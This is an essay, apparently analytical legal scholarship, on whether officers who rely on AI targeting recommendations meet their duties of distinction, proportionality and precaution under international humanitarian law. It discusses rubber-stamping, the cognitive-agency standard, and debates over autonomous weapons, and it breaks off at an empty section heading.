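# Can Reliance on Algorithmic Recommendations Satisfy a Human Duty under the Law of War?

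## The duties, the decisions and the software that advises on them

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting. Several of its rules require judgement. Before an attack, someone has to check that the target is military, estimate the harm to civilians and decide whether it would be excessive. Armed forces now use software for parts of this work, including programs that find targets, rank them and recommend which to strike. Lawyers and governments disagree about how far people can rely on such recommendations and still fulfil their legal duty.

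An officer in a targeting cell, the team that prepares strikes, is looking at a building on a screen. The software has labelled it a weapons store with a confidence score of 87 per cent, and below is a button marked "approve". The officer may open the file, study the imagery, ask an analyst why the software picked this building, and press the button because the answer is convincing. Or the officer may see the high score and press the button at once. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving a machine's output without forming a judgement on it. The log entry and the strike would be the same either way. Does pressing the button perform the officer's duty in both cases, in one, or in neither?

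The officer is imaginary, but tools with similar controls exist. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Target Workbench, an application whose optional AI scans data for signs of civilians near a target. Users confirm or reject each detection, and the additional data can then go into the check for civilian harm. Burgos-Herrera, speaking for the makers, stressed that the AI informs decision-makers and does not decide.

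### Whom the law binds

IHL applies almost only during armed conflict, and it binds every party to the conflict, including non-State armed groups. All 196 States have ratified the Geneva Conventions, the treaties at the centre of this law, according to *Frequently asked questions* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The detailed rules on attack are in a later treaty, Additional Protocol I of 1977, which governs international armed conflicts. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* lists 175 parties to it. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in December 1977 but never ratified it. Israel, India and Turkey do not appear on the list at all.

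States outside the Protocol still have similar duties, because many of its rules are also customary law. The ICRC's *Customary IHL* defines custom as rules that come from "a general practice accepted as law" and exist independently of any treaty; many of them also bind armed groups in internal conflicts. In its online casebook, the ICRC matches the main precautions in Article 57 of the Protocol to rules 15 to 21 of its numbered list of rules it regards as customary. A non-party can still dispute the exact wording, which matters when an argument depends on a single phrase of the treaty.

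A State's officers, pilots and analysts examine photographs and weigh risks on its behalf, and the conduct of its armed forces counts in law as the conduct of the State. Software has no obligations under IHL. Stewart and Hinds (2023) write in *Algorithms of war* that the responsibility to comply lies with individuals and their commanders, not with computers.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

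Article 48 sets out the basic rule of distinction. The parties to a conflict must distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and must direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. The same article forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as those not directed at a specific military objective.

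Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. An ammunition truck easily meets both conditions. A school that fighters used last month and have since left probably does not, even if last month's data still mark it as a base. In case of doubt, the Protocol presumes that a person is a civilian and that a school, house or place of worship is a civilian object. It gives no percentage at which doubt ends, so an officer who sees a score of 87 per cent still has to answer the legal question.

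Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both sides of that comparison are forecasts, so the test is what a commander could expect before the attack, not how many people died in it. An attack may be lawful even if some civilians die. The rule sets no ratio between civilian lives and military gain, and no common unit for comparing them.

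Article 57 adds precautions. Everyone conducting military operations must take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must not launch an attack that would break the proportionality rule. Attackers must call off or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians.

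These duties continue after a target has been approved. A speaker at a Sanremo roundtable on precautions described them as continuous, usually lasting until the attack is carried out and sometimes continuing during it (International Institute of Humanitarian Law [IIHL], 2021). They fall on whoever has the authority and practical ability to take the precautions. Some States have declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given level, but the speaker saw no basis for that limit in the treaty's text. The officer at the screen may therefore carry part of the duty even if a general approved the campaign.

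These duties do not require a commander to see everything in person. On joining the Protocol, Australia declared that commanders necessarily base their decisions on their assessment of the information from all sources available to them at the time, and Austria declared that the information actually available is determinative. Algeria tied "feasible" to the circumstances, information and means available at the time. Commanders have always depended on scouts, pilots and intelligence analysts, and the law has always allowed it. But a commander can question a scout. Stewart and Hinds say people should cross-check an AI system's output against other sources, as they should with any source in war, but that verifying its accuracy may be extremely difficult and at times impossible.

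### From the objective to the assessment

A strike results from many decisions by many people. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the joint targeting cycle, the procedure through which armed forces select and attack targets, in six phases that need not run in strict order. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases. The weapons store on the officer's screen would pass through every phase.

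The cycle starts with a commander's objective, such as cutting off the enemy's rockets in one district. In mid-2025, Blanchard and Bruun thought AI support for setting objectives was more an aspiration than a practice, although wargaming software may influence them indirectly.

The next stage is target development, in which analysts identify possible targets, verify them and rank them by priority. Software plays a large part in this stage. It can search satellite images, drone footage and intercepted signals faster than analysts can, and nominate what it finds. It may also propose a person as a target because data on their daily movements correlate with the movements of others already under suspicion. Such a correlation is a lead, and someone still has to decide whether to treat it as proof that the person is a lawful target.

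Planners then compare the means of attack and estimate what each would do to the surroundings. Tools like Target Workbench can help at this stage. Other programs map critical infrastructure around the target or model likely casualties. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and IHL, to help choose a munition for a target. A commander then assigns aircraft, artillery or some other force, and software can show which weapons are available and suitable.

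During execution, the crew must find the target again, confirm that it still matches the file, and strike. AI can track a moving target or alert an operator when a listed person reaches a certain place. The duty to cancel matters most at this stage, because a family may have moved into the building since the planners made their estimate. In assessment, the last stage of the cycle, people judge what the strike achieved, using software that detects damage in images or contributes to the report. Their findings inform later operations.

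The officer gives approval late in this sequence. By then, the officer is working with data-shaped information, which software has already selected, ranked or produced from data, often in several layers. Stewart and Hinds warn that a small flaw in one algorithm's recommendation can feed into a second process and then a third, until the source of the error is almost impossible to trace. An officer who checks the final recommendation carefully may still be checking it against information that earlier software selected or produced, and a building that no program flagged does not appear on the screen.

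Proponents expect AI to make the cycle faster and more accurate, and to help protect civilians. That is plausible for some tasks, since a program that spots people an analyst would have missed gives the officer a better basis for deciding. But Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* describes a risk that a faster cycle encourages over-reliance on unverified output. Some steps also cannot go faster. Armed forces watch an area to learn its "pattern of life", the routine comings and goings of the people there, and they have to wait for those routines to happen. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the responsible commander said his forces had not had time to establish a pattern of life. Stewart and Hinds argue that old footage would not have helped, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people in the city behaved.

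### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision support system gathers, sorts or analyses data and may recommend a course of action, but a human decides what to do. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A supervisor may be able to override it, but it can work without one. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines.

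Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support systems by who decides about the individual target. The user of an autonomous weapon makes a general decision beforehand, for instance to allow attacks on a certain type of vehicle within a certain area for a certain number of hours, and the weapon applies that decision to individual vehicles. With decision support, a person is supposed to decide about each vehicle. This means that if an autonomous weapon mistakes a farmer's lorry for a missile launcher, it attacks the lorry unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system harms the farmer only if a person believes the label and acts on it.

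The legal question about an autonomous weapon is whether its user could foresee and control what it would do, and whether a judgement made before activation still holds an hour later. With decision-support software, the question is how much weight a person may put on the output when making the judgement.

This contrast depends on the human really deciding, which the equipment alone cannot guarantee. The American Patriot air defence system detects and selects targets. In manual mode the operator engages them, and in "auto-fire" mode the system does so independently, so the same machine can fall on either side of the line depending on its setting. Training can matter as much as the setting. In 2003 Patriot batteries twice fired at friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified as missiles. A later investigation, which Stewart and Hinds cite, found that the operators "were trained to trust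 the system's software". An operator trained this way may add very little to the machine's classification, even when the operator gives the final command.

Routine can have the same effect. Suppose that in the first week an officer receives three recommendations a day and spends two hours on each. By the third month one arrives every few minutes, the officer has approved nearly all the earlier ones, and each approval immediately directs a weapon at the target through a link to the fire-control system. The software is the same and is still documented as decision support. Blanchard and Bruun describe the end point as a "de facto" autonomous weapon, with an operator who exercises only nominal oversight and passively approves what the system recommends. They also see this danger in reported Israeli practice in Gaza. They suggest that policymakers look at how and when people interact with a system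 in a given use, since a fixed category may miss such changes. For the same reason, the software's label is weak evidence of whether the officer has performed the legal duty.

### What remains to be answered

Whether the officer's click performs the duty depends first on whether a human must perform it. Article 57 assigns its main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Only humans could do either in 1977, when the article was adopted, so the phrase may require a human or merely assume one. The article can also be read as requiring an analysis without specifying who or what must complete it.

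If a human must perform the duty, the law must also specify what that person has to do. The requirement could range from giving formal authorisation to personally working through every step of the analysis. The standard of cognitive agency falls between these two and requires the person to apply their own mind to the decision conscientiously and intentionally.

Blanchard and Bruun report broad recognition that IHL lets people use automated technology to support, inform and implement aspects of the judgements it requires. They also report wide acceptance that this permission has limits, and continuing debate about how to express them. The limits may differ by task, since a program that counts the vehicles in a yard takes over much less of the officer's duty than one that rates the expected deaths as acceptable.

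## Whether existing law requires a human to perform the duty

No rule of international law expressly addresses the use of AI in war. Anyone who thinks that a human must perform the duties in Article 57 has to derive that requirement from older rules about how States act or from the wording of the article. In *Exercising Cognitive Agency*, Lewis and Sweeney (2025) set out such a derivation step by step. They present it as an account of existing law, not a proposal for reform, although they qualify nearly every step with "arguably".

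### A State acts only through people

The argument starts from the law of State responsibility, the rules on when a State has committed a wrong. A State is a legal person that can owe duties, but it has no body or mind with which to carry them out. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, wrote in its commentary to Article 2 of its articles on State responsibility that "the State cannot act of itself". An act of the State must involve something that a person or group did or failed to do. The Commission relied on a 1923 advisory opinion, *German Settlers in Poland*, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that States "can act only by and through their agents and representatives".

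Lewis and Sweeney argue that a State ultimately gives the authority to act in its name, such as a commander's authority over an attack, only to natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies or other legal persons. They know of no rule in the law of armed conflict that recognises an artificial agent as having the capacity to act for a State in this way. A human must therefore administer the performance of the duty, meaning that the State must carry it out through a human. If a State relied solely on a machine, with no authorised human administering that performance, it would not have performed its duty.

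The word "solely" makes this conclusion narrower than it sounds. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an area is a human with the State's authority, and the law can ascribe the resulting attack to that commander. The officer who sees a score of 87 per cent and immediately presses "approve" also has the State's authority. The premise alone excludes neither case, only an arrangement with no responsible person behind the system. Such arrangements must be rare, because someone has to configure the system and switch it on. To exclude the officer's approval, Lewis and Sweeney need a second premise about what goes on in the officer's mind.

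The derivation also does not hold for every duty. The Commission was explaining when a State is responsible for a wrong. Lewis and Sweeney "reverse-engineer" this to argue that if a breach must trace back to a human, then so must performance. But a State that has to keep a minefield fenced seems to comply as long as the fence stands, whoever or whatever repairs it. The inference is stronger for a duty like verification, which consists of an action someone takes.

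Several governments have made statements consistent with the premise that existing law requires a human to perform the duty. The US Law of War Manual is authoritative legal guidance for American military personnel, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*. Section 6.5.9.3 places the obligations on persons, not weapons: "it is persons who must comply with the law of war". Switzerland wrote in 2016 that the Geneva Conventions and their Protocols were "undoubtedly conceived" with States and individual humans in mind as agents. In 2024 ten States, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, wrote that IHL imposes obligations on States, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines".

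The ICRC goes further. It wrote in 2019 that combatants have a unique obligation to make the judgements that the rules on hostilities require, and that they cannot transfer this responsibility to a machine or an algorithm. The three government statements identify who owes the duty but leave open whether a person could meet it by using a machine that does the judging. A government can therefore endorse the premise and still accept extensive automation, as the United States appears to do.

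### The wording of Article 57

Lewis and Sweeney read the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" as addressing the precautions that follow it to a particular set of natural persons. This reading is natural because people ordinarily do the planning and deciding. Other parts of the article do not specify who must act. Constant care "shall be taken", and an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" when the facts change. The drafters had no reason in 1977 to distinguish precautions that need a human from those that do not, though a lawyer could argue from the difference in wording that only the main precautions need one.

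The drafters argued about the rank of the person responsible. The Swiss delegation complained that the phrase was unclear and might burden junior personnel with responsibilities that belonged to their superiors. Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden raised similar concerns. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, a very large majority of delegations nevertheless wanted a single provision for all situations, including close combat, in which a junior officer may have to make grave decisions about civilians. Because every side assumed that a human would decide, the record cannot show whether the delegates would have insisted on it.

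Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, recounts this history but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that because the phrase covers all levels of command, it covers the commanders who order autonomous weapons into battle. He would extend responsibility even to people who develop, review and approve the weapons. On this reading, a human decides upon the attack by deploying the system, which may then select the target.

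Jensen supports the point with a scenario from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot flies to a target hidden by bad weather. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system, and gathers no intelligence and does no legal analysis. Such attacks are routine, but in Ekelhof's scenario a targeting cell that included a lawyer had already reviewed that particular target. The example therefore shows that someone other than the person who releases the bomb can judge the target, but not that a target can go without human judgement. For that, Jensen needs the further claim that a decision to deploy a weapon counts as a decision upon each attack the weapon later makes. The wording of Article 57 allows that reading but does not require it.

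### Whether an old assumption still binds

The assumption that a human decides may simply reflect the technology of 1949 and 1977, when States adopted the treaties. Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen quotes, calls the human-centred approach "merely a product of the history" of this law. The drafters presumably also assumed that pilots would be in their aircraft, yet hardly anyone reads the Protocol as forbidding drones.

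Lewis and Sweeney found no State that expressly regards artificial agents as capable of administering the performance of its duties, but they concede that this silence does not amount to agreement with their premise. They argue that the existing position holds until there is enough evidence that States are deliberately trying to change it by a recognised method of making law. In a companion article, *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020), Jensen puts the burden of proof on the other side, arguing that the law does not currently require a human to decide whom to attack because States have not agreed to that requirement.

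The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the law's silence, and each has the better default for a different question. Jensen's is better for deciding whether the law prohibits a weapon, because the International Court of Justice found in 1996 that no rule makes the legality of using a weapon depend on specific authorisation. Lewis and Sweeney's is better for deciding who can act in a State's name, since a thing does not acquire legal capacity merely because nobody has denied it. The officer's case depends on the second question, as few people doubt that an armed force may own software that recommends targets.

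Jensen's inference is also weak because states can disagree about what a rule means without the rule ceasing to exist. SIPRI (2021), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the dispute over autonomous weapons as one about what type and degree of human–machine interaction compliance with IHL requires. A lack of consensus on that point leaves the meaning of Article 57 uncertain, so it does not show that the article allows machines to perform the duty.

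The United States may be starting to accept less human involvement in targeting. It revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a human initiates them. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

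This falls short of the change Lewis and Sweeney have in mind, because an unpublished plan for future operations is weak evidence of what any State believes the law is. The document itself refers to "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying exclusively on AI. If armed forces openly acted on such a doctrine and other States accepted it as lawful, the premise would be harder to defend.

Another objection is that the law already gives legal status to things that are not human. Companies have it, some legal systems have extended it to rivers, and an Argentine court held that a puma was a subject of rights and could therefore be a victim of cruelty. Lewis and Sweeney regard such cases as arguably one of a kind and found none in which an AI system had received legal rights, capacities or duties. The examples also give the objection little support. The puma's status let the court treat it as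 a victim, which is very different from letting it carry out a duty on behalf of Argentina. A company, like a State, needs people to act for it. The cases do show that lawmakers can create new kinds of legal person, but so far none has done so for targeting software. American regulators have treated algorithms as tools of whoever uses them. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they must give specific reasons for refusing credit, with no special exemption for AI.

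The argument from capability is harder to answer. It holds that if a program estimates civilian harm more accurately than any officer, the law should no longer insist on the officer. Lewis and Sweeney reply that this confuses administering the performance of a duty with executing the cognitive tasks within it. If the law allows it, a program might do a cognitive task such as counting the people in a building, while the officer remains the person through whom the State meets its duty and who must ensure that the count is good enough. Similarly, a taxpayer who uses software to calculate every figure is still the one who files the return.

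This reply refutes the idea that competence confers legal capacity, since a program does not become an agent of the State by counting better than the officer. But it preserves the premise by making it require little of the human. If software may execute one task, perhaps it may execute the next, until the human contributes little more than a signature. Lewis and Sweeney leave open whether a machine may execute a given task partly or wholly, and say that the question must be answered separately for each duty.

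### The view that results are enough

Jensen's main claim is that the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not specify who must complete it. On this reading, a weapon that can complete the analysis as well as a person can satisfies the law. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) had already framed the legal question as whether autonomous weapon systems comply with the law. Paul Ney, then General Counsel of the US Department of Defense, said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". He considered human control a potentially useful means of applying the law's principles, but not an end in itself.

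Jensen goes through Article 57 to show that no paragraph stands in the way:

- Whether a weapon can tell a military target from a civilian one depends on its technology, and on tests against the legal standard.
- The duty to choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm applies in the same way to every weapon, old or new.
- The duty to cancel an attack becomes a design requirement. The weapon must be able to stop when its own sensors or an outside source reveals a change.
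- The choice between several targets that offer a similar advantage inherently requires judgement, Jensen accepts, so a weapon that makes this choice must be able to make it correctly.

States would check these abilities when they review a new weapon before using it. Consistent with this view, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) concludes that one of these rules, distinction, limits when and where armed forces may use autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on them.

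This view is attractive because it keeps attention on the people the law protects. A family whose building is attacked by mistake is no better off if a human made the mistake. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, similarly challenges critiques that depend on the weapon not being human.

The view combines a claim about existing law with a claim about what the law should be, and the two need different kinds of support. Those who say that no existing rule requires a human decision have to answer the ICRC's contrary reading of the same articles. Jensen also proposes that the standard for these weapons "should be" the "best application possible" and not the "best application humanly possible". Ney made both kinds of claim when he said that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

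A test based on results also needs a way to tell whether a result is correct. Investigators can often do this for distinction, since they can find out afterwards whether a truck carried ammunition, but they have no comparable way to check a proportionality judgment. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes, asks how a system could learn the proportionality rule when its training would need precise labels that "almost cannot exist by design". Kurosaki responds that the reasonable commander standard, which is based on what a reasonable and reasonably informed commander would have decided, is not intrinsically tied to commanders and could be adapted for machines. That may be so, but until States agree on a replacement, the machine's answer is still judged by what a human would reasonably have decided.

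Even on Jensen's results-only view, the officer could not rely on the label "weapons store" alone. The label answers only part of one question in Article 57. It does not show who is inside or whether the expected harm would be excessive, and if neither a person nor a program has assessed those matters, the analysis is incomplete. Jensen's view would make the officer's thinking irrelevant only if the software had carried out the whole analysis to the standard the law requires.

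### The freedom not to fire

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons even on the assumption that these weapons can follow IHL as well as soldiers or better. Their reason is that IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, so a soldier or commander may always decide to hold fire.

Shany and Shereshevsky take their central example from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. The philosopher Michael Walzer made the example famous among writers on the ethics of war. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Shooting him would have been lawful, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature". A weapon that attacks every lawful target it finds would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that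 militaries with such weapons would always use all the force the law permits, instead of using it selectively.

Other critics of autonomous weapons have appealed to compassion, which machines lack. But soldiers also feel anger and hatred, and Heller insists that a fair comparison must include the times they kill civilians deliberately. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid this difficulty by basing their case on a soldier's ability to choose, whether the soldier relents out of pity or on a whim. They connect this ability with human dignity, because soldiers keep some authorship of their actions and the people they target can still hope to be spared.

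Someone facing attack might reasonably care less about this hope than about the weapon's error rate. The authors accept that if autonomous weapons dramatically reduced harm and suffering, this could outweigh their argument, which therefore raises the burden of justification but is not an absolute bar. They also admit that engineers might one day build restraint into a weapon, so that it spared someone like the man Orwell spared. That would weaken the argument from the permissive structure of IHL, though the restraint would still be programmed. They saw few indications that States had concrete plans for such a system.

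This moral argument is difficult to turn into a legal requirement. Shany and Shereshevsky find no rule of IHL that explicitly requires human control. The nearest support is the principle of humanity, which they would apply through the Martens clause, a provision more than a century old that invokes "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience". Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect, and Kurosaki uses it to argue for autonomous weapons if they would spare more civilians. A 2009 ICRC guidance document made a similar argument, deriving from humanity and military necessity a duty to use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, but key States and commentators largely rejected that duty. Shany and Shereshevsky add that if humanity can create new duties, governments may claim that necessity creates new permissions, for instance to attack a militant group's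 financial assets.

They find stronger support in human rights law, which also applies in armed conflict. The Human Rights Committee, the United Nations expert body that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, interprets the right to life as including a life with dignity. In General Comment 36, written while Shany was a member, the Committee raises concerns about autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment". In its view, States should not develop or operate such weapons unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other relevant international law.

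When IHL and human rights law conflict in combat, IHL normally prevails because it is more specialised. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that there is no conflict here, because IHL does not address whether death by machine offends dignity, much as it barely addresses privacy and data protection. Human rights law can therefore fill the gap. A supporter of Jensen could reply that IHL regulates attacks in great detail, so its lack of a rule on who or what must decide leaves the choice to States. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that human rights law has almost never governed targeting decisions in combat, and that General Comment 36 raises difficult questions without resolving them. They doubt that States will accept their argument, and as a matter of policy they would prefer new rules written for autonomous weapons. Their case is therefore strongest as an argument about what the law should be,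 and their claim about existing law is tentative.

It also does not carry over directly to decision support. An officer who defers to a recommendation has still chosen to defer and could have refused. Shany and Shereshevsky consider this formal ability to refuse sufficient, even under heavy pressure, and draw a comparison with criminal law, which holds soldiers responsible for what they do in the chaos of battle. On their principle, even an officer who presses "approve" at once has exercised enough choice. They think the legality of such tools depends mostly on the separate questions of whether the software is accurate and whether people can check it.

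That view seems to give too much weight to the officer's click. Orwell held his fire because he could see the man holding up his trousers as he ran. The officer sees a label, a score and a button, and being free to refuse does little to protect the people in the building if nothing on the screen could give the officer a reason to refuse.

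## What a person must do for the duty to count as performed

An officer who is free to refuse a recommendation can still approve it without thinking. If the duty requires more than that freedom, there must be a standard for what the officer does before approving a recommendation. Dustin Lewis, research director of Harvard Law School's Program on International Law and Armed Conflict, proposed one in a July 2024 lecture at the Asser Institute in The Hague. According to Loria's report of the lecture, the core idea is that a natural person's performance of an obligation "cannot be satisfied solely by relying on algorithms and data-shaped information or recommendations".

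The word "solely" allows a person to rely on software, provided that the person adds something. Lewis called this addition cognitive agency and defined it in the lecture as an operation of mind or intelligence by one or more humans. This definition is vague, since an officer who reads a score and clicks has also used a mind in some way. Lewis developed the idea further in his writing before and after the lecture.

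### From understanding the tool to judging its output

Lewis (2022), in *On ‘Responsible AI’ in War*, asked what must be true for a State to respect international law when it uses AI in an armed conflict. He started from the premise that only humans can carry out the State's obligations, and listed what those humans would arguably have to do. They would have to understand well enough how the tool performs in the particular circumstances and what effects it will have. Before using it, they would have to work out which law applies and judge whether the use would be lawful. They would have to impose the limits that the law requires, and reconsider them if the circumstances changed materially. Afterwards, they would have to assess whether the use had been lawful and, if not, help hold the State responsible.

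An armed force could do much of this before the officer's shift begins. Engineers can test the program, lawyers can review it, and a commander can forbid its use in certain districts. The chapter offers less guidance on what the officer must do when a particular recommendation appears. Lewis and Sweeney addressed that question in January 2025 by making the decision-maker's own thinking part of the standard.

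Lewis's claim about the law also became stronger. At the lecture, he described cognitive agency as an "extra-legal" notion because it was not in widespread use. Six months later, he and Sweeney presented it as part of existing law. The two statements are compatible, because a requirement can exist before it has a name. But the second needs evidence that the law already imposes this requirement on States.

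### The parts of the definition

Lewis and Sweeney define cognitive agency as a "conscientious and intentional operation of mind" through which one or more people with the State's authority ensure that an obligation's cognitive tasks, meaning the mental work it requires, are done.

For Lewis and Sweeney, being "conscientious" means acting with an awareness of the obligation, which is narrower than the everyday sense of being careful. An officer who studies a building for an hour only to find out whether the bomb will get through the roof has been careful but not conscientious in this sense. Lewis and Wiheba (2026), in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, specify that the person must be aware of the obligation's content. A vague memory that there is some rule about civilians would presumably not be enough.

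"Intentional" means the person sets out to perform the obligation in good faith. Officers do not meet this condition if they know the rule but fill in each box only to make the file look complete, or if they leave a report unopened for fear of what it contains.

The person must also ensure that someone or something performs each required task to a sufficient standard, which Lewis and Sweeney take from whichever rule is at issue. They allow for a human to do the task alone or, "if permissible", for software to do it or help a human do it. They regard only a human working without AI as beyond question.

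The last condition, ensuring that the task is done well, matters most because an officer cannot meet it without taking some step to that end. An officer who does nothing can still be aware of the duty and sincere about it.

Doing the mental work is not enough either. Lewis and Sweeney contrast a civilian deciding whether to flee a threatened district with a commander who weighs expected harm before an attack. The civilian may estimate the danger as carefully as any analyst, but only the commander's thinking forms part of the State's performance of its obligation.

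Lewis and Wiheba, who apply the framework to relief and protection work, ask whether the responsible human "remains capable of exercising sufficient cognitive agency". Such a person must understand the obligation, intend to perform it in good faith, evaluate the relevant information, exercise judgement where the situation warrants it, and take responsibility for decisions made in reliance on AI. A test of capability suits an official deciding whether to adopt a system, who needs to know whether its users will be able to think for themselves. It is less useful for judging a past strike, because an officer who was capable of thinking it through may have approved it without doing so.

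### Why rubber-stamping fails

According to Lewis and Sweeney, rubber-stamping an AI output would arguably not count as cognitive agency, because the person's operation of mind would be inadequate. An officer who does this has done nothing to find out whether the software, or anyone else, has performed the required tasks well enough, even if the officer knows Article 57 well and sincerely wants to spare civilians. The officer gives the recommendation the State's authority without thinking about it, which is the sole reliance that Lewis ruled out in 2024.

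On this account, a good result does not make up for the failure. If the building turns out to be an empty weapons store, no civilian has suffered, but the officer would have approved a strike on a full apartment block just as readily. Lewis and Sweeney write that failing to exercise cognitive agency "would contribute to a breach". The word "contribute" seems right, because other people may have done the necessary thinking. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot relies on the targeting cell, and the State need not have neglected its duty. An unthinking approval does the most damage when everyone earlier in the process has relied on the final approver to think.

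Lewis and Sweeney distinguish this standard from *mens rea*, the guilty state of mind that a prosecutor must prove to convict someone of a crime. Both concern what a person was thinking, but cognitive agency is a condition for the State to perform its obligation, not for punishing an individual. An officer who approves an unread recommendation may honestly believe that the target is lawful. A prosecutor might then be unable to prove the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires, and the officer could be acquitted even though the State had failed to perform its duty.

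### Where moral judgement fits

Some obligations, such as the proportionality rule, require a value judgement as well as fact-finding. Lewis and Sweeney see two ways to fit such judgements into their scheme. In the first, moral agency is separate from cognitive agency, and the law arguably reserves it for humans. In the second, moral judgement is part of cognitive agency, so a person who must decide whether harm is excessive exercises both at once.

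They adopt the combined version because they think it may better reflect how the legal rules are built. It also avoids splitting a commander's decision into a technical half and a moral half, since in practice the facts a commander looks for already depend on what the commander thinks matters.

The combined version also has a drawback. If the law reserves moral agency to humans as a separate requirement, software may not make the value judgement, however much it helps with the facts. If moral judgement is instead one cognitive task among others, the same "if permissible" applies to it, which leaves open whether software may make it. Lewis and Sweeney suggest only that duties involving value judgements might call for a specific kind or degree of human thought.

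### Three officers and one recommendation

Suppose three officers, Adams, Baker and Clark, each receive a recommendation to strike a building that software has labelled a weapons store. All three have the authority to approve the strike and have had the same training in IHL.

- Adams sees the label and approves without opening the file.
- Baker opens it and finds that the label rests on two drone images and an intercepted call. She asks an analyst when the drone took the images, learns that it was that morning, looks at them herself and approves.
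- Clark does not look at the sources. He knows that the army tested this program on the same task, with the same sensors and on similar buildings in the same region, and that it made fewer mistakes than experienced analysts. He checks that the present case matches those conditions, then approves.

Adams has rubber-stamped the recommendation. He may have been aware of the duty and meant well, but he did not ensure anything. The case is harder if his program is the same well-tested one that Clark uses. Adams does not know about the tests and would have trusted an untested program just as much, so he has still not exercised cognitive agency himself. But the commander who introduced the program may have studied the test results and ordered officers to rely on it. Since the definition refers to "one or more humans", the commander and Adams might satisfy it together. Lewis and Sweeney do not explain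 how to combine the contributions of several people, so it is unclear under their test whether the State has performed its duty here.

Baker comes closest to what most people would call verifying a target, but she still relied on much that she could not check, including the analyst's word and the translation of the call. *Information Privacy and Just War Theory* quotes the philosopher Holly M. Smith, who writes that a military leader whose lieutenants recommend bombing a compound has an obligation to investigate whether enemy soldiers or innocent civilians are inside. The article adds that the leader probably cannot do this without relying on larger institutions. The duty therefore cannot require Baker to work alone.

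It is less clear how far back she has to look if the same software picked those two images out of several thousand. Lewis and Sweeney require a "sufficient standard" but do not say how many layers of processing a person must look behind to meet it. Her check also covers only the label, so the duties concerning civilian harm still have to be performed.

Clark's case shows how much the framework leaves open. Lewis and Sweeney say that a person might, in certain circumstances, rely on "sufficiently validated" technology that gives fuller and more accurate information about the surroundings and the presence of civilians. They add that one might argue that people sometimes ought to rely on it. So Clark does not fail the duty merely because he skipped the sources. He is aware of the duty, acts in good faith and has a reason to believe that the program does this task well.

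Whether that is enough depends on whether the law allows software to perform this task at all and on what makes validation sufficient. The test settles neither question, and the definition specifies no error rate, no independent tester and no date after which the army must test again. Lewis and Wiheba expect the user to evaluate a tool's outputs and challenge them where warranted. Clark can do this only if he would notice that a case falls outside the tests, for instance because the enemy began storing weapons in a new type of building last week.

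Clark's reliance nevertheless seems closer to Baker's than to Adams's. He has judged whether this program deserves trust in this case, though not what the images show. But he has to keep making that judgement. If he stops comparing cases with the test conditions after the two-hundredth correct label, he will be doing what Adams does, with a better program. Experiments on how people treat machine advice suggest that this is a serious risk.

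### Objections to the standard

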